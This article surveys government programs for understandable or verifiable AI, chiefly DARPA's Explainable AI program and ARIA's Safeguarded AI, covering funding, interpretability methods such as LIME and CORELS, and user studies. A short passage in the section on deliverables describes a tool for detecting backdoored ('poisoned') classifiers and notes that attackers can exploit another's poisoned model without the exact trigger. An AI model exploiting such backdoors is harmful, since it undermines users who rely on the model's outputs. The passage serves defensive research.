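# Government research programs for safer AI designs: Explainable AI, Safeguarded AI and how to give such programs influence

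## What a government research program for safer AI designs is

A government research program for safer AI designs is a publicly funded effort, with a stated goal and a deadline, to build AI systems that people can understand or verify. Writers on research policy call such programs mission-oriented, in contrast to funding that lets scientists follow their curiosity at their own pace. The earliest program covered here is Explainable AI (XAI), which the US Department of Defense's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced in 2016 and ran from 2017 to 2021. The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which borrows many of DARPA's methods, began its Safeguarded AI program in 2024 and plans to run it until 2027. DARPA has also funded programs that combine machine learning with logical reasoning. The agencies started these programs because the most capable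 AI systems have inner workings that even their makers cannot interpret.

### Why opaque models worry the people who pay for them

An end-to-end model is a neural network that its developers train as one piece, from raw input to final output. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that use adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the network can do its task. Nobody decides what any particular weight stands for, and a large model has billions of them.

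DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals that opened the program, describes early AI systems that drew logical inferences over symbols. A person could more or less follow these inferences, and the systems could print a trace of their steps as an explanation. But they were expensive to build and failed easily in the complexity of the real world. Researchers got better results by letting machines form their own internal representations from data, but the new systems could not produce such a trace.

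DARPA's example of someone with this problem is an intelligence analyst. Suppose that software searches a huge store of video and flags one clip for her, which shows people loading two trucks. The scene comes from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the slides that Gunning (2016) showed to prospective applicants. She must decide whether to report the clip, spend an afternoon on it or discard it. She knows that such software raises many false alarms, and that its accuracy can fall as new material becomes less like the material it learned from. She could ask a colleague why he picked the clip, but the software gives her only the clip and perhaps a score. She cannot tell whether it reacted to the cargo, in which case the clip could matter, or to the camera angle, in which case it does not.

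For the agency that pays, the analyst's problem becomes a question of whether anyone will be willing to use the system. DARPA wanted to field more AI, and opacity was an obstacle. Its *RDT&E Project Justification* (2018), written to support its budget request to Congress, argues for XAI on the grounds that developers, users and senior leaders need enough confidence to deploy AI, and that most machine learning systems either give no explanation or give one that means nothing to the user. It adds that the established methods for testing and verifying military systems apply only to systems that do not learn and that operate in well-understood surroundings, so a vehicle steered by a neural network is delivered without rigorous evidence that it is safe.

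A paradigm is the dominant way of building AI at a given time. Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA* divides the history of AI into three waves: systems that describe, systems that predict by statistical learning, and a hoped-for third kind that builds explanatory models of the world and adapts to context. A program for safer designs has to take a position on the current paradigm, which can change while the program runs. In its 2016 call for proposals, DARPA listed deep neural networks as one of several opaque techniques, along with random forests and support vector machines (older statistical methods for sorting data into classes). Today the paradigm is the large neural network that developers pretrain on huge data sets and then refine by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

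### The ARPA model, step by step

Both agencies organize their programs roughly on the model made famous by DARPA, which was originally called ARPA. A program manager, called a Programme Director at ARIA, is an official on a temporary appointment who conceives a program, wins approval for it, chooses the teams and steers them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*, a 2021 briefing for members of Congress, DARPA's flat organization gives these managers trust, autonomy and room for risk. Congress has also given DARPA flexible hiring and contracting rules, which bring in people and firms that might otherwise avoid working for the military. David Gunning, whose slides are mentioned above, was the manager who launched XAI. DARPA formulated the program in 2015 and the research began in 2017, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*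 by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues.

The manager then publishes a broad agency announcement, a public call that describes the problem and the goal and leaves the method to the applicants. DARPA published XAI's on August 10, 2016, met prospective applicants the next day and closed the call on November 1. The call excluded research that would mainly bring "evolutionary improvements to the existing state of practice". This phrase is standard in DARPA's calls and reflects the purpose of its model, which leaves small improvements to others.

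A program announcement divides the work into technical areas, numbered parts that each have their own task and often their own funding call. XAI had two. Teams in the larger area were to build learning systems that explain themselves, and a team in the other was to study the psychology of explanation and advise the builders. ARIA divided Safeguarded AI into areas for mathematical theory, software that implements the theory, user interfaces and applications.

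Within a technical area, the manager usually funds several teams that take different routes to the same goal, expecting some to fail. For the main area of XAI, Gunning told applicants to expect 8 to 12 teams, each receiving roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year. Each team was to pair a machine learning group with specialists in human-computer interaction.

XAI was divided into phases. In the first, which lasted 18 months, each team demonstrated its system on test problems it chose itself. In the second, which lasted 30 months, all teams worked on the same problems. Between phases, a program manager can compare the teams, drop some and redirect others. A funder can also cancel a whole technical area, as ARIA did with the machine learning area of Safeguarded AI, for which it had planned an £18 million award.

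Someone other than the funded teams has to judge the results. For XAI, the government supplied the evaluator and refused proposals for the role. DARPA asked the evaluator to define the common problems, measure each system's accuracy and the effect of its explanations on users, and run existing machine learning methods with a basic interface on the same problems as a baseline. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a comparable role in its current call for cybersecurity work, where a central "red team" partner attacks each system the funded teams build.

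The last step is the handover to a user, which DARPA calls transition. XAI's teams had to give the government working software with its source code and documentation, and DARPA encouraged them to release it on open-source terms. A military service, another agency or a company is then supposed to take the result further, because DARPA does not operate what it funds.

With an ordinary research grant, a scientist proposes a question, other scientists review the proposal, and the funder pays for a few years and mostly waits for publications. DARPA excluded grants from its Explainable AI program (XAI) and instead offered contracts and other negotiated agreements. These required teams to report progress and spending every month, attend six program reviews in four years and host a DARPA visit at least once a year. This supervision makes it possible to test a dozen teams on the same problems, which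 grant holders have little reason to agree to. It also commits every team to one official's view of the problem, formed before the work began.

### Three aims: explain, replace, check

Programs that promise "trustworthy" AI can mean quite different things by it, and three aims need separating.

A program may try to explain the existing kind of model. Researchers leave the network unchanged, or nearly so, and add something that shows a user why it produced a given output. XAI mainly took this approach, although DARPA also funded some of its teams to build models that are easier to interpret.

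A program may instead try to replace the design. In 2022 DARPA asked for AI architectures that "deeply integrate symbolic reasoning with data-driven machine learning", for a program called Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR). A neuro-symbolic system combines neural networks with explicit rules or logic, in the hope of keeping the networks' ability to learn while regaining some of the traceability of the older systems.

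The remaining aim is to surround the model with checks, so that nobody needs to understand the network if something outside it limits what it can do. DARPA's Assured Autonomy program set out to enforce safety constraints on vehicles and other machines with learned components, and to build monitors that detect when conditions have drifted from those in training. The first plan for Safeguarded AI was stricter, with a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI's output through only if it carried a checked proof of safety.

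The aims overlap within an agency. In its 2018 budget papers, DARPA described Assured Autonomy as an outgrowth of Explainable AI. But the aims require different evidence, and a demonstration that one has been met is little evidence that the other two have. An explanation must be true to the model and useful to its reader. A new architecture must perform nearly as well as the one it would replace, or nobody will want it. A safety check is only as good as the description of safety it uses.

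### The programs and what they cost

ARIA gives £59 million for Safeguarded AI, but there is no reliable total for XAI. DARPA's budget papers list the program's funding for each fiscal year (the US government's year, which starts the previous October), and the figures change between editions. The 2018 papers list $11.1 million for fiscal 2017, $18.4 million for 2018 and a request of $22.0 million for 2019. DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $17.4 million for 2018, $18.8 million for 2019 and a request of $26.1 million for 2020. The four years add up to $73.4 million if the later figure is used wherever there are two. But the 2020 figure is only a request, and DARPA ended up with about $3 million less than it requested for 2019. Neither edition gives a figure for fiscal 2021, when the program ended.

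The yearly sums are at least plausible, since Gunning's 8 to 12 teams at $800,000 to $2 million each would cost between $6.4 million and $24 million a year, not counting the evaluator and the psychologists. They are also small for DARPA, whose whole budget was $3.5 billion in fiscal 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service. XAI's budget line did not reach one percent of that in any of the four years. There is no reliable figure for ANSR either. DARPA called for proposals for the program in June 2022, as McCormick (2022) reported in *DARPA Seeking Proposals for ANSR Program to Improve Trustworthy AI*.

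| Program | Agency | Dates | Published budget | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI (XAI) | DARPA, US | 2017–2021 | No total; yearly lines of $73.4m for fiscal 2017–2020, the last a request | Explain: help users understand, suitably trust and manage learned systems |
| Assured Autonomy | DARPA, US | From fiscal 2018 | No total; yearly lines of $58.8m for fiscal 2018–2020, the last a request | Check: guarantee safety properties of machines with learned components |
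| Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) | DARPA, US | Call in June 2022 | No reliable figure | Replace: build symbolic reasoning into machine learning |
| Safeguarded AI | ARIA, UK | 2024–2027 | £59m | Check: use AI agents to model and verify critical systems |

### Uptake

Uptake is the use of a program's results by people the program did not pay, above all the developers of leading AI models. A government needs uptake for its money to affect how AI is built, but a program's milestones do not measure it.

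An XAI team could complete every milestone without anyone outside the program opening its files. The milestones for builders were demonstrations on their own problems, then evaluations on common problems, then delivery of software libraries and toolkits. In the schedule that Gunning showed to applicants, the government's own evaluator accepts the toolkits at the end. After that, according to DARPA's program web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the toolkits would be available for transition to defense or commercial use. To prepare for this step, DARPA told teams to budget for two extra trips to Washington in the last two years, for "possible demonstrations and transition discussions".

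DARPA named recipients for other programs in the same budget papers. It listed the intelligence community and the operational commands as partners for a program on extracting meaning from text, and a year later it planned to hand the results of a networking program to the military's commercial network operators. DARPA named no recipient for XAI in either year. The XAI entries are only a few lines long, so an office may still have been waiting for the tools, but DARPA could report progress to Congress without identifying one.

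Companies may not use a program's results even when they are good. A company that trains large models has its own deadlines and customers, and no obligation to the agency. Research code that works on a test problem may need years of engineering before it works in a product, and the milestones of a four-year program seldom fund that work. AI systems may also change before the research is finished, since DARPA set its goals for XAI in 2016 and expected the toolkits in 2021.

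A program's aim also affects how hard it is to get its results adopted. The analyst's office could adopt an explanation tool without anyone's permission, as long as it has access to the model that the tool explains. Operators can put a check around a system they bought, and a regulator could require them to. A new architecture spreads only if the people who build the leading models decide to use it.

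## Choosing which part of the model to change: DARPA's Explainable AI program

An official who wants AI that people can understand has to decide which part of the model to change. Researchers can alter a neural network so that it produces explanations along with its answers, replace it with a model that people can read, or leave it alone and fit a simpler model to its behavior. DARPA's Explainable AI program (XAI) funded all three approaches.

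### How DARPA set up the program

DARPA spent about a year surveying researchers before it published its call for proposals. In their 2021 retrospective in *Applied AI Letters*, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues recall that in 2015 deep networks had just begun to dominate image recognition, the press was speculating about superintelligence, and a few methods for explaining models already existed. Eleven development teams started work in May 2017, along with a team at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition that studied the psychology of explanation. The US Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator.

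*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the two problem areas the developers worked in, data analytics and autonomy. Data analytics covered problems like the intelligence analyst's, with images, video or text. In autonomy, a system learned by trial and error to control something like a simulated drone, and an operator decided which missions to give it.

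| Team leader | Approach | Problem area |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Deep networks, some built from modules, with further networks trained to explain them | Both |
| Charles River Analytics | Causal model built by experimenting on a trained network | Both |
| UCLA | Graphs that break a scene into parts, combined with deep networks | Both |
| Oregon State | Programs in which deep networks make some of the decisions | Autonomy |
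| PARC | Deep networks linked to a model of human cognition | Autonomy |
| Carnegie Mellon | Reinforcement learning with more readable policies | Autonomy |
| SRI International | Deep networks that show the evidence for an answer | Analytics |
| Raytheon BBN | Deep networks whose internal units carry labels | Analytics |
| UT Dallas | Probabilistic logic models, without deep learning | Analytics |
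| Texas A&M | Simple models trained to mimic deep ones | Analytics |
| Rutgers | Training examples chosen to teach a user what the model inferred | Analytics |

DARPA had planned to give all the teams common problems in the second phase, but it dropped this plan when the managers decided they would learn more from many approaches in many domains. This was probably good for variety, but it removed the direct comparison that would have shown which strategy worked best. DARPA had also asked the psychology team for a computational model of explanation, which Gunning, Vorm and colleagues admit was "a bridge too far". The team instead produced descriptive models, which the evaluator used in judging the developers' user studies. Gunning left in 2019, and Matt Turek managed the program for its last two years.

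### Deep explanation

DARPA's "deep explanation" strategy keeps the neural network but modifies it or adds to it. In a 2017 update, DARPA listed four ways to do this and named six of the eleven teams as working on them.

Some teams used attention mechanisms, which assign a weight to each part of the input. Developers can display the weights to show which parts of a picture influenced the answer. Others built a network from small modules with separate jobs, so that a person can follow the intermediate steps. Raytheon BBN's team tried to find out what makes each internal unit respond and named the units accordingly. If the units for wheels and handlebars are active, the system can report those parts as its reason for classifying an object as a bicycle. The remaining option was to train a second network to write explanations. In DARPA's example, this network justifies the label "downy woodpecker"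 by citing the bird's black and white plumage and the red spot on its crown.

Deep explanation starts from the most accurate kind of model for images, video and text, but its explanations may not describe what happened inside the network. Gunning and Aha note that a second network could generate explanations without explicitly identifying the features that the original network uses. For example, the second network could learn that people mention the red spot when they describe downy woodpeckers, and mention the spot even if the classifier had responded to the tree trunk.

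Saliency maps, which highlight influential regions of an image, have a different problem. They show which regions mattered but not how the network used them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, compares two maps for a picture of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. She also complains that researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem.

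### Interpretable models

An interpretable model needs no separate explanation because people can read the model itself. DARPA's category of interpretable models included rule lists, probabilistic models and causal models. UT Dallas worked on probabilistic models related to decision trees. Users can trace a prediction through these models, correct them and add background knowledge. A causal model records which factors influence which others, so a user can ask how the outcome would have changed if one factor had been different.

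Rule lists are the easiest to show. Rudin gives one that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years of release. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else.

Although this looks like a rule of thumb, a learning algorithm called CORELS found it in data from Broward County, Florida. Among all possible rule lists f, CORELS looks for the one with the smallest value of

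(share of training cases that f misclassifies) + λ × (number of rules in f)

λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when doing so reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Searching through every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

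Rudin compares the result with COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about a person, but its error rates on the Florida data are similar to those of the three rules.

Interpretable models take more work, however. Someone who knows the field has to decide what counts as readable and which features to use, and finding the best model is often computationally hard. Interpretable models also need features that are meaningful on their own, such as age or number of prior offenses. Single pixels are not, and no short list of rules about them will recognize a truck.

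### Model induction and LIME

In model induction, researchers treat the trained system as a black box. They vary its inputs, record its outputs and fit a simpler model to the results. The best-known method is Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME), which *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced some months before DARPA's call. XAI did not fund this work, though a semiconductor research program that DARPA co-sponsored paid for part of it.

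LIME explains one prediction at a time. It relies on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply in the neighborhood of a single case. For a case x, LIME chooses the explanation

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the black box, and f(x) is the probability it assigns to some label. G is a family of models that people can read, such as linear models with few terms, and g is one member of G. πₓ measures how close another input is to x, L measures how badly g reproduces the outputs of f near x, and Ω(g) measures how complicated g is. "Argmin" picks the g that makes the sum as small as possible. Like the CORELS formula, this one adds an error term to a penalty for complexity, but LIME's error term measures disagreement with the black box instead of wrong predictions about the world.

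In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues tested, the error term is

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over altered copies of x. For each copy, z is the form that the black box takes as input, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which parts of x are still present. For an image, the parts are patches of similar pixels, and LIME removes a patch by graying it out. The closeness πₓ(z) equals exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets how quickly closeness falls off. It is 1 for x itself and shrinks toward zero for copies that differ a lot. The complexity term Ω(g) is infinite if g uses more than K parts and zero otherwise, so g can use at most K parts.

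A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose that the software from the previous section gives a frame of its truck video a probability of 0.90 for "loading activity". To keep the sums short, divide the frame into two patches, the crates and the road. When LIME grays out the road, the probability falls to 0.30. When it grays out the crates instead, the probability only falls to 0.80. Let closeness be 1 for the original frame and 0.5 for each altered copy. LIME then looks for a weight a for the crates and a weight b for the road that minimize

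(0.90 − a − b)² + 0.5 × (0.30 − a)² + 0.5 × (0.80 − b)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 1.5a + b = 1.05 and a + 1.5b = 1.30, so a = 0.22 and b = 0.72. The road counts for about three times as much as the crates, which gives the analyst good reason to doubt the software. If she wants only one patch in the explanation (K = 1), LIME shows her the road, because the best model using only the road has an error of about 0.05, compared with 0.44 for the best model using only the crates.

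The analyst worried that the software might be reacting to the camera angle, but LIME could not show this because a camera angle is not a patch. Ribeiro and colleagues make the same point about a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". They also concede that a linear explanation fails if the black box behaves in a complicated way even close to x, although LIME can measure the mismatch and show it to the user.

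Chance also affects the weights, because a real image has many patches and LIME tries only a random sample of the possible combinations. In the example, the weight of the crates would be 0.10 if the sample lacked the copy without the road, and 0.30 if it lacked the copy without the crates. Ribeiro and colleagues consider their method fairly robust to such noise, because distant copies count for little. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), a paper on this issue, disagrees and identifies sources of uncertainty in LIME that users should not overlook.

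The best evidence that LIME can help people is a small experiment with a deliberately flawed classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented LIME, trained the classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME's explanations, three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment shows that LIME can help trained people find a crude flaw, but it did not test subtler flaws or sound models.

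Several XAI teams worked on other kinds of model induction. Texas A&M trained simple models to imitate deep ones. Charles River Analytics systematically added and removed concepts that a user would recognize, to build a causal model of how each affected the network. Rutgers chose the few training examples that would best teach a person what a model had inferred.

Rudin objects to the whole strategy. If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, people could use it instead of the black box, so every explanation of this kind must be wrong somewhere. A simple model that agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time is wrong about it in the other 10 percent of cases, and the user does not know which ones.

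Even a model that closely matches another model's predictions can misdescribe how that model computes them. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on factors that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. She would call models like ProPublica's summaries of predictions rather than explanations.

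LIME is meant to be accurate only near one case, which answers part of this objection. In tests on simple classifiers that used at most ten features for any prediction, LIME recovered more than 90 percent of the features that mattered. But Ribeiro and colleagues could run these tests only because they could read the classifiers and list the features that mattered, and nobody has such a list for a large neural network.

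### The trade-off that DARPA assumed

DARPA justified funding all three strategies by showing applicants a chart of predictive accuracy against explainability. The chart placed deep learning at the accurate but opaque end, decision trees at the readable but less accurate end, and other techniques in between. Gunning labeled the explainability scale "notional", meaning that he had no measurements for it. The program was supposed to improve techniques across this range so that future developers could choose the right balance for each application.

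Rudin reprints the chart as a "fictional depiction" and calls the trade-off a myth. She points out that the chart is not based on data and that neither axis has units. She finds that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well on data with meaningful features, such as medical or criminal records.

Her own example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed data set, the algorithms' performance differed by at most one percent. But because the researchers could understand their models, they found mistakes in the data and in their assumptions. Correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm would have, and the most accurate models at the end were simple.

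Ribeiro and colleagues found evidence for the same point when they trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. It got 94.0 percent right on test posts from the same collection, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. The researchers removed many such words and trained a second version, which scored only 88.6 percent on the test posts. On a new set of web pages about religion, the second version scored 69.0 percent and the original 57.3 percent. A developer who looked only at the test score would have chosen the worse classifier, and might have thought that removing the header words had made the classifier less accurate in general.

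By the end of the program, its managers had also moved away from the curve. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues report evidence that explainability can improve performance, though they say it may not always do so. Turek's main example in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a slide presentation about the program's results, is Guided Zoom, a technique that Bargal, Zunino and colleagues (2018) developed with partial funding from XAI.

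Guided Zoom deals with classes that are hard to tell apart, such as similar species of bird. On these problems, a network's top guess is often wrong while the right answer is among its next few guesses. On a set of dog pictures, the network Bargal and colleagues used ranked the right breed first 86.9 percent of the time and in its top five 98.9 percent of the time.

Guided Zoom starts with the training images that the network classified correctly and uses a saliency method to find the region that contributed most to each prediction. It cuts out this patch, blacks out part of it in the image, and repeats the search to find further patches. It then trains a second network on the patches alone. For a new image, Guided Zoom takes the first network's top three or five predictions and finds the patches that support each one. The second network scores how well these patches fit the predicted class,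 and a weighted sum of both networks' scores determines the final prediction.

According to Turek, this raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on birds, from 86.9 to 88.3 percent on dogs and from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on aircraft. The published paper gives slightly higher figures for dogs (88.4) and aircraft (89.1).

These gains are real but limited. The method only reorders a short list of guesses, and Bargal and colleagues tested it on three collections of 10,000 to 20,000 images each. When they started from a stronger network, accuracy rose less, from 86.5 to 87.6 percent on birds and from 89.9 to 90.7 percent on aircraft. No person reads an explanation at any point in Guided Zoom. It uses a saliency method made for explanation to improve prediction, and the resulting system is harder to understand because it has two deep networks instead of one. This is evidence that research on explanation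 can improve accuracy, but it does little to answer the question behind DARPA's curve, which was whether a model that people can understand would be as accurate as one they cannot.

### Rudin's case for replacing the model

Rudin concludes that decisions that deeply affect people's lives, such as parole or medical treatment, should not rely on an explained black box if an interpretable model can do the job. She also objects that a black box makes it hard for judges to account for information it leaves out. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, so the judge is supposed to combine the score with this information. A judge who cannot see how the score is calculated does not know how far to adjust it, and may not even know that the seriousness of the crime is missing.

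Complicated models also make clerical errors more likely. If staff make a mistake in one percent of the entries on a 130-item form, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one mistake, and two people with identical histories may get different decisions.

Rudin blames the market for the popularity of black boxes, since a company cannot charge for each use of a model made of three rules that anyone can copy. She therefore suggests a mandate forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require companies that introduce a black box to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. She says that in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, she has never come across a high-stakes problem that required a black box.

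The usual reply is that no interpretable model of the time could match deep networks on images and language. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote in 2016 that a linear model with five to ten features may suit medicine but is no use for text. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought "major performance gains" in computer vision, and her claim that interpretable models are equally accurate is mainly about structured data. For images, she claims only that developers can build some forms of interpretability into a network without losing accuracy.

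The two sides are largely talking about different problems. Rudin's best examples use tables of facts about people, while DARPA had asked for systems that handle video, images and simulated drones. Her criticism therefore applies more to DARPA's chart than to its decision to work on deep networks. It would have been more damaging if DARPA had chosen parole or credit decisions as its test problems.

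For language, the reply still holds for the leading models, which are opaque pretrained networks. But researchers are now developing language models with a readable internal structure, and *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys this work. One design, the concept bottleneck, makes a network compute its output from a set of named concepts that a person can inspect. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) examines whether such designs remain competitive as models grow. Small interpretable models would not refute the reply, because the advantage of today's leading models comes largely from their size.

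### What the program delivered

The plan called for software from the developers, and for theory reports and a working computational model from the psychology team. At the end, DARPA put the program's code, papers, reports and lessons learned on a public website called the XAI Toolkit. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues expected the toolkit to interest anyone who uses AI in practice and needs to check how well it performs. The evaluator contributed a system for scoring the design of user studies. The teams had tested their explanations on about 12,700 people in such studies.

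Turek describes some of the tools, including a system from Rutgers and GE Healthcare that shows similar and contrasting examples to explain why an algorithm detected a collapsed lung in a scan. UC Berkeley developed a self-driving system that accepts advice in the form of written rules. Carnegie Mellon made a tool for finding "poisoned" classifiers, which an attacker has tampered with so that they give wrong answers when a hidden trigger appears in the input. As of September 2020, a person with this tool did better than the automated detectors alone. The researchers also found that an attacker does not need the exact trigger, so other people can exploit a model that someone else poisoned.

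The toolkit collects separate methods, which fits the managers' conclusion that there is no universal solution to explanation. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues compare the problem to that of a doctor, who has to explain the same diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board. They thought systems that could adjust their explanations to the person like this were still well beyond the state of the art.

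## Testing whether explanations help people: the Explainable AI user studies

DARPA wanted explanations that help people do a job, so the program had to test them on people. Gunning and Aha admit that measuring explainability automatically would be convenient, but conclude that only psychological experiments with users can show whether an explanation works.

### What the program measured

In 2016, DARPA planned five measures of how well explanations work. Satisfaction is how clear and useful users rate an explanation. To test users' mental models, meaning their pictures of how the system works, researchers ask them to predict what the system will do next or how they could intervene. Task performance is whether users make better decisions with the explanation than without it. Appropriate trust is whether they follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Correctability,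 which DARPA marked as "extra credit", is whether they can find and fix the system's errors.

The intelligence analyst with the truck video could do well on some of these and badly on others. She might like the explanations and correctly guess which clips the software will flag, yet still report as many false alarms as before. She might notice that the software reacts to the road but have no way to change this. Gunning and Aha's 2019 article left correctability out of its table of measurement categories but kept it in a diagram.

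The experiments had four conditions. In three of them, users worked with the explainable system and saw full explanations, partial explanations or none. In the fourth, a control group used a state-of-the-art system that could not produce explanations.

An invented example shows why DARPA needed all four groups. Suppose analysts judge 70 percent of clips correctly with the ordinary system, 66 percent with the explainable system with its explanations turned off, 74 percent with its full explanations, and 73 percent with highlighted image regions only. The explanations add eight points, but an office that switched from the ordinary system would gain only four, because the explainable system is four points worse without them. The written part of the explanation adds just one point to the highlighting. No group works without AI, so the design cannot show whether the analysts would have done better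 alone.

The Naval Research Laboratory, the program's evaluator, wrote a template for these experiments with help from the psychology team. In the first phase, the developers who built the explanations then ran the studies that tested them. The laboratory's safeguard was its Explanation Scoring System. According to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, it rates the design of a user study, including the task, the choice of users, the hypothesis, the data collection and the analysis. A well-designed study can therefore score highly even if the explanation it tested is poor.

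*Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023), by psychologists from the institutions that advised the program, also presents a scale for the explanations themselves. This Explanation Scorecard ranks explanations by how much they help a user work out what the AI is doing. At the lowest of its seven levels, a system shows which features it looked at, as a saliency map does. Higher levels add examples of successes and failures, the rules behind a decision, and the reasons for mistakes. At level six the user can change an input and watch the result, and at level seven the user can give feedback that changes the system. The psychologists applied the scale to recent research and found that many systems still offered only low-level explanations.

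### What the teams found

Researchers supervised about 1,900 of the 12,700 participants, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 did the experiments on their own, many through services like Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay.

According to Turek's summary of the results, people preferred systems that explained their decisions over those that only gave decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for the user to need them. They helped most when the AI was wrong and in unusual cases. The effort of reading them could make performance worse, and measurements of how well they worked could change over time.

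These findings are fairly consistent with each other. If the AI is right and the user would have agreed anyway, an explanation takes up her time and cannot improve her answer. It can improve her answer only by leading her to reject a mistake or accept a correct answer she doubted. Turek gives no effect sizes, though, so his summary shows the direction of the effects but not whether they were large enough to matter to a military office.

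Radiologists who worked with the example-based system for collapsed lungs from Rutgers and GE Healthcare predicted the algorithm's answer better than they predicted the patient's actual condition. This is good evidence that the examples taught them how the algorithm behaves, but it does not show that their diagnoses improved.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), by the Charles River Analytics team, reports that people formed "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems and that these were often hard to dislodge. The team also found that many high-scoring game-playing agents were so brittle that they did not lend themselves to explanation.

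### Oregon State's experiments with game-playing agents

Oregon State's team wanted to know whether people who understand a task, but not AI, could decide when to let an agent act for them. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested 124 people on a simple strategy game in which an agent controls a tank and chooses which of four areas to attack. One group saw no explanations, one saw saliency maps, one saw bars that broke down the rewards the agent expected from each choice, and one saw both the maps and the bars.

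In a two-hour session, participants predicted each of 14 decisions by the agent before seeing it. At the end they described how they thought the agent worked, and the researchers scored these descriptions. Only the group given both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than the group given no explanations. On predictions, the reward bars helped more than the saliency maps, but success varied so much from one decision to the next that no type of explanation was clearly best. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues add in *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* that no group showed signs of improving with practice.

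The team suspected that people could not form a coherent picture of the agent because it had no coherent model of the game. It had learned which moves lead to good results but had not learned to predict what would happen next. So they built a new agent for a version of StarCraft 2 that predicts the next state of the game and searches through possible moves, and they showed users part of this search. In a study with 22 students, the 11 who saw the search made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, compared with 20 from the 11 who saw a version with no look-ahead. The study was small and counted what people said, so it is weak evidence that seeing the search helped them judge the agent.

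The researchers also noticed that participants had to invent their own procedure for studying the agent, which took effort away from understanding it. They adapted the after-action review, which the US Army developed in the 1970s, for use with AI. A facilitator first explains the setting and the agent's objective. For each decision, the user says what should happen, then what did happen, why it happened and what she has learned from it. At the end she draws general conclusions about the agent.

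To test the procedure, the team asked people who knew strategy games but had no background in AI to find ten flaws in the agent's reasoning. Everyone had the same explanations, but only one group followed the review procedure. That group reported an average of 13.2 problems per person, compared with 6.3 in the other group. People who follow a checklist might report more problems whether or not they are real, so the researchers also measured recall (the share of the ten flaws that a person found) and precision (the share of a person's reports that described real flaws). The review group did significantly better on both.

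The experiment shows that a good procedure makes explanations more useful. It does not show how much the explanations themselves contributed, because both groups saw them. The researchers also did not test the steps of the procedure separately. They think that asking for a prediction before each move kept people from passively accepting what the agent did. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) suggests that labeling problems may also have helped, by leading people to think about kinds of flaws instead of single mistakes.

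### Berkeley's advice to self-driving cars

UC Berkeley's team worked on correctability, the measure that DARPA had treated as optional. In earlier work with the Honda Research Institute, *Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles* (2019), researchers trained a driving model to take advice in ordinary language. One network turned the advice into a form that the vehicle's controller could use. With advice, the model predicted the correct controls more accurately than the baseline models and attended to the things the advice mentioned. The researchers had only short video clips, so each piece of advice applied to a whole clip, and they suggested trying general rules next.

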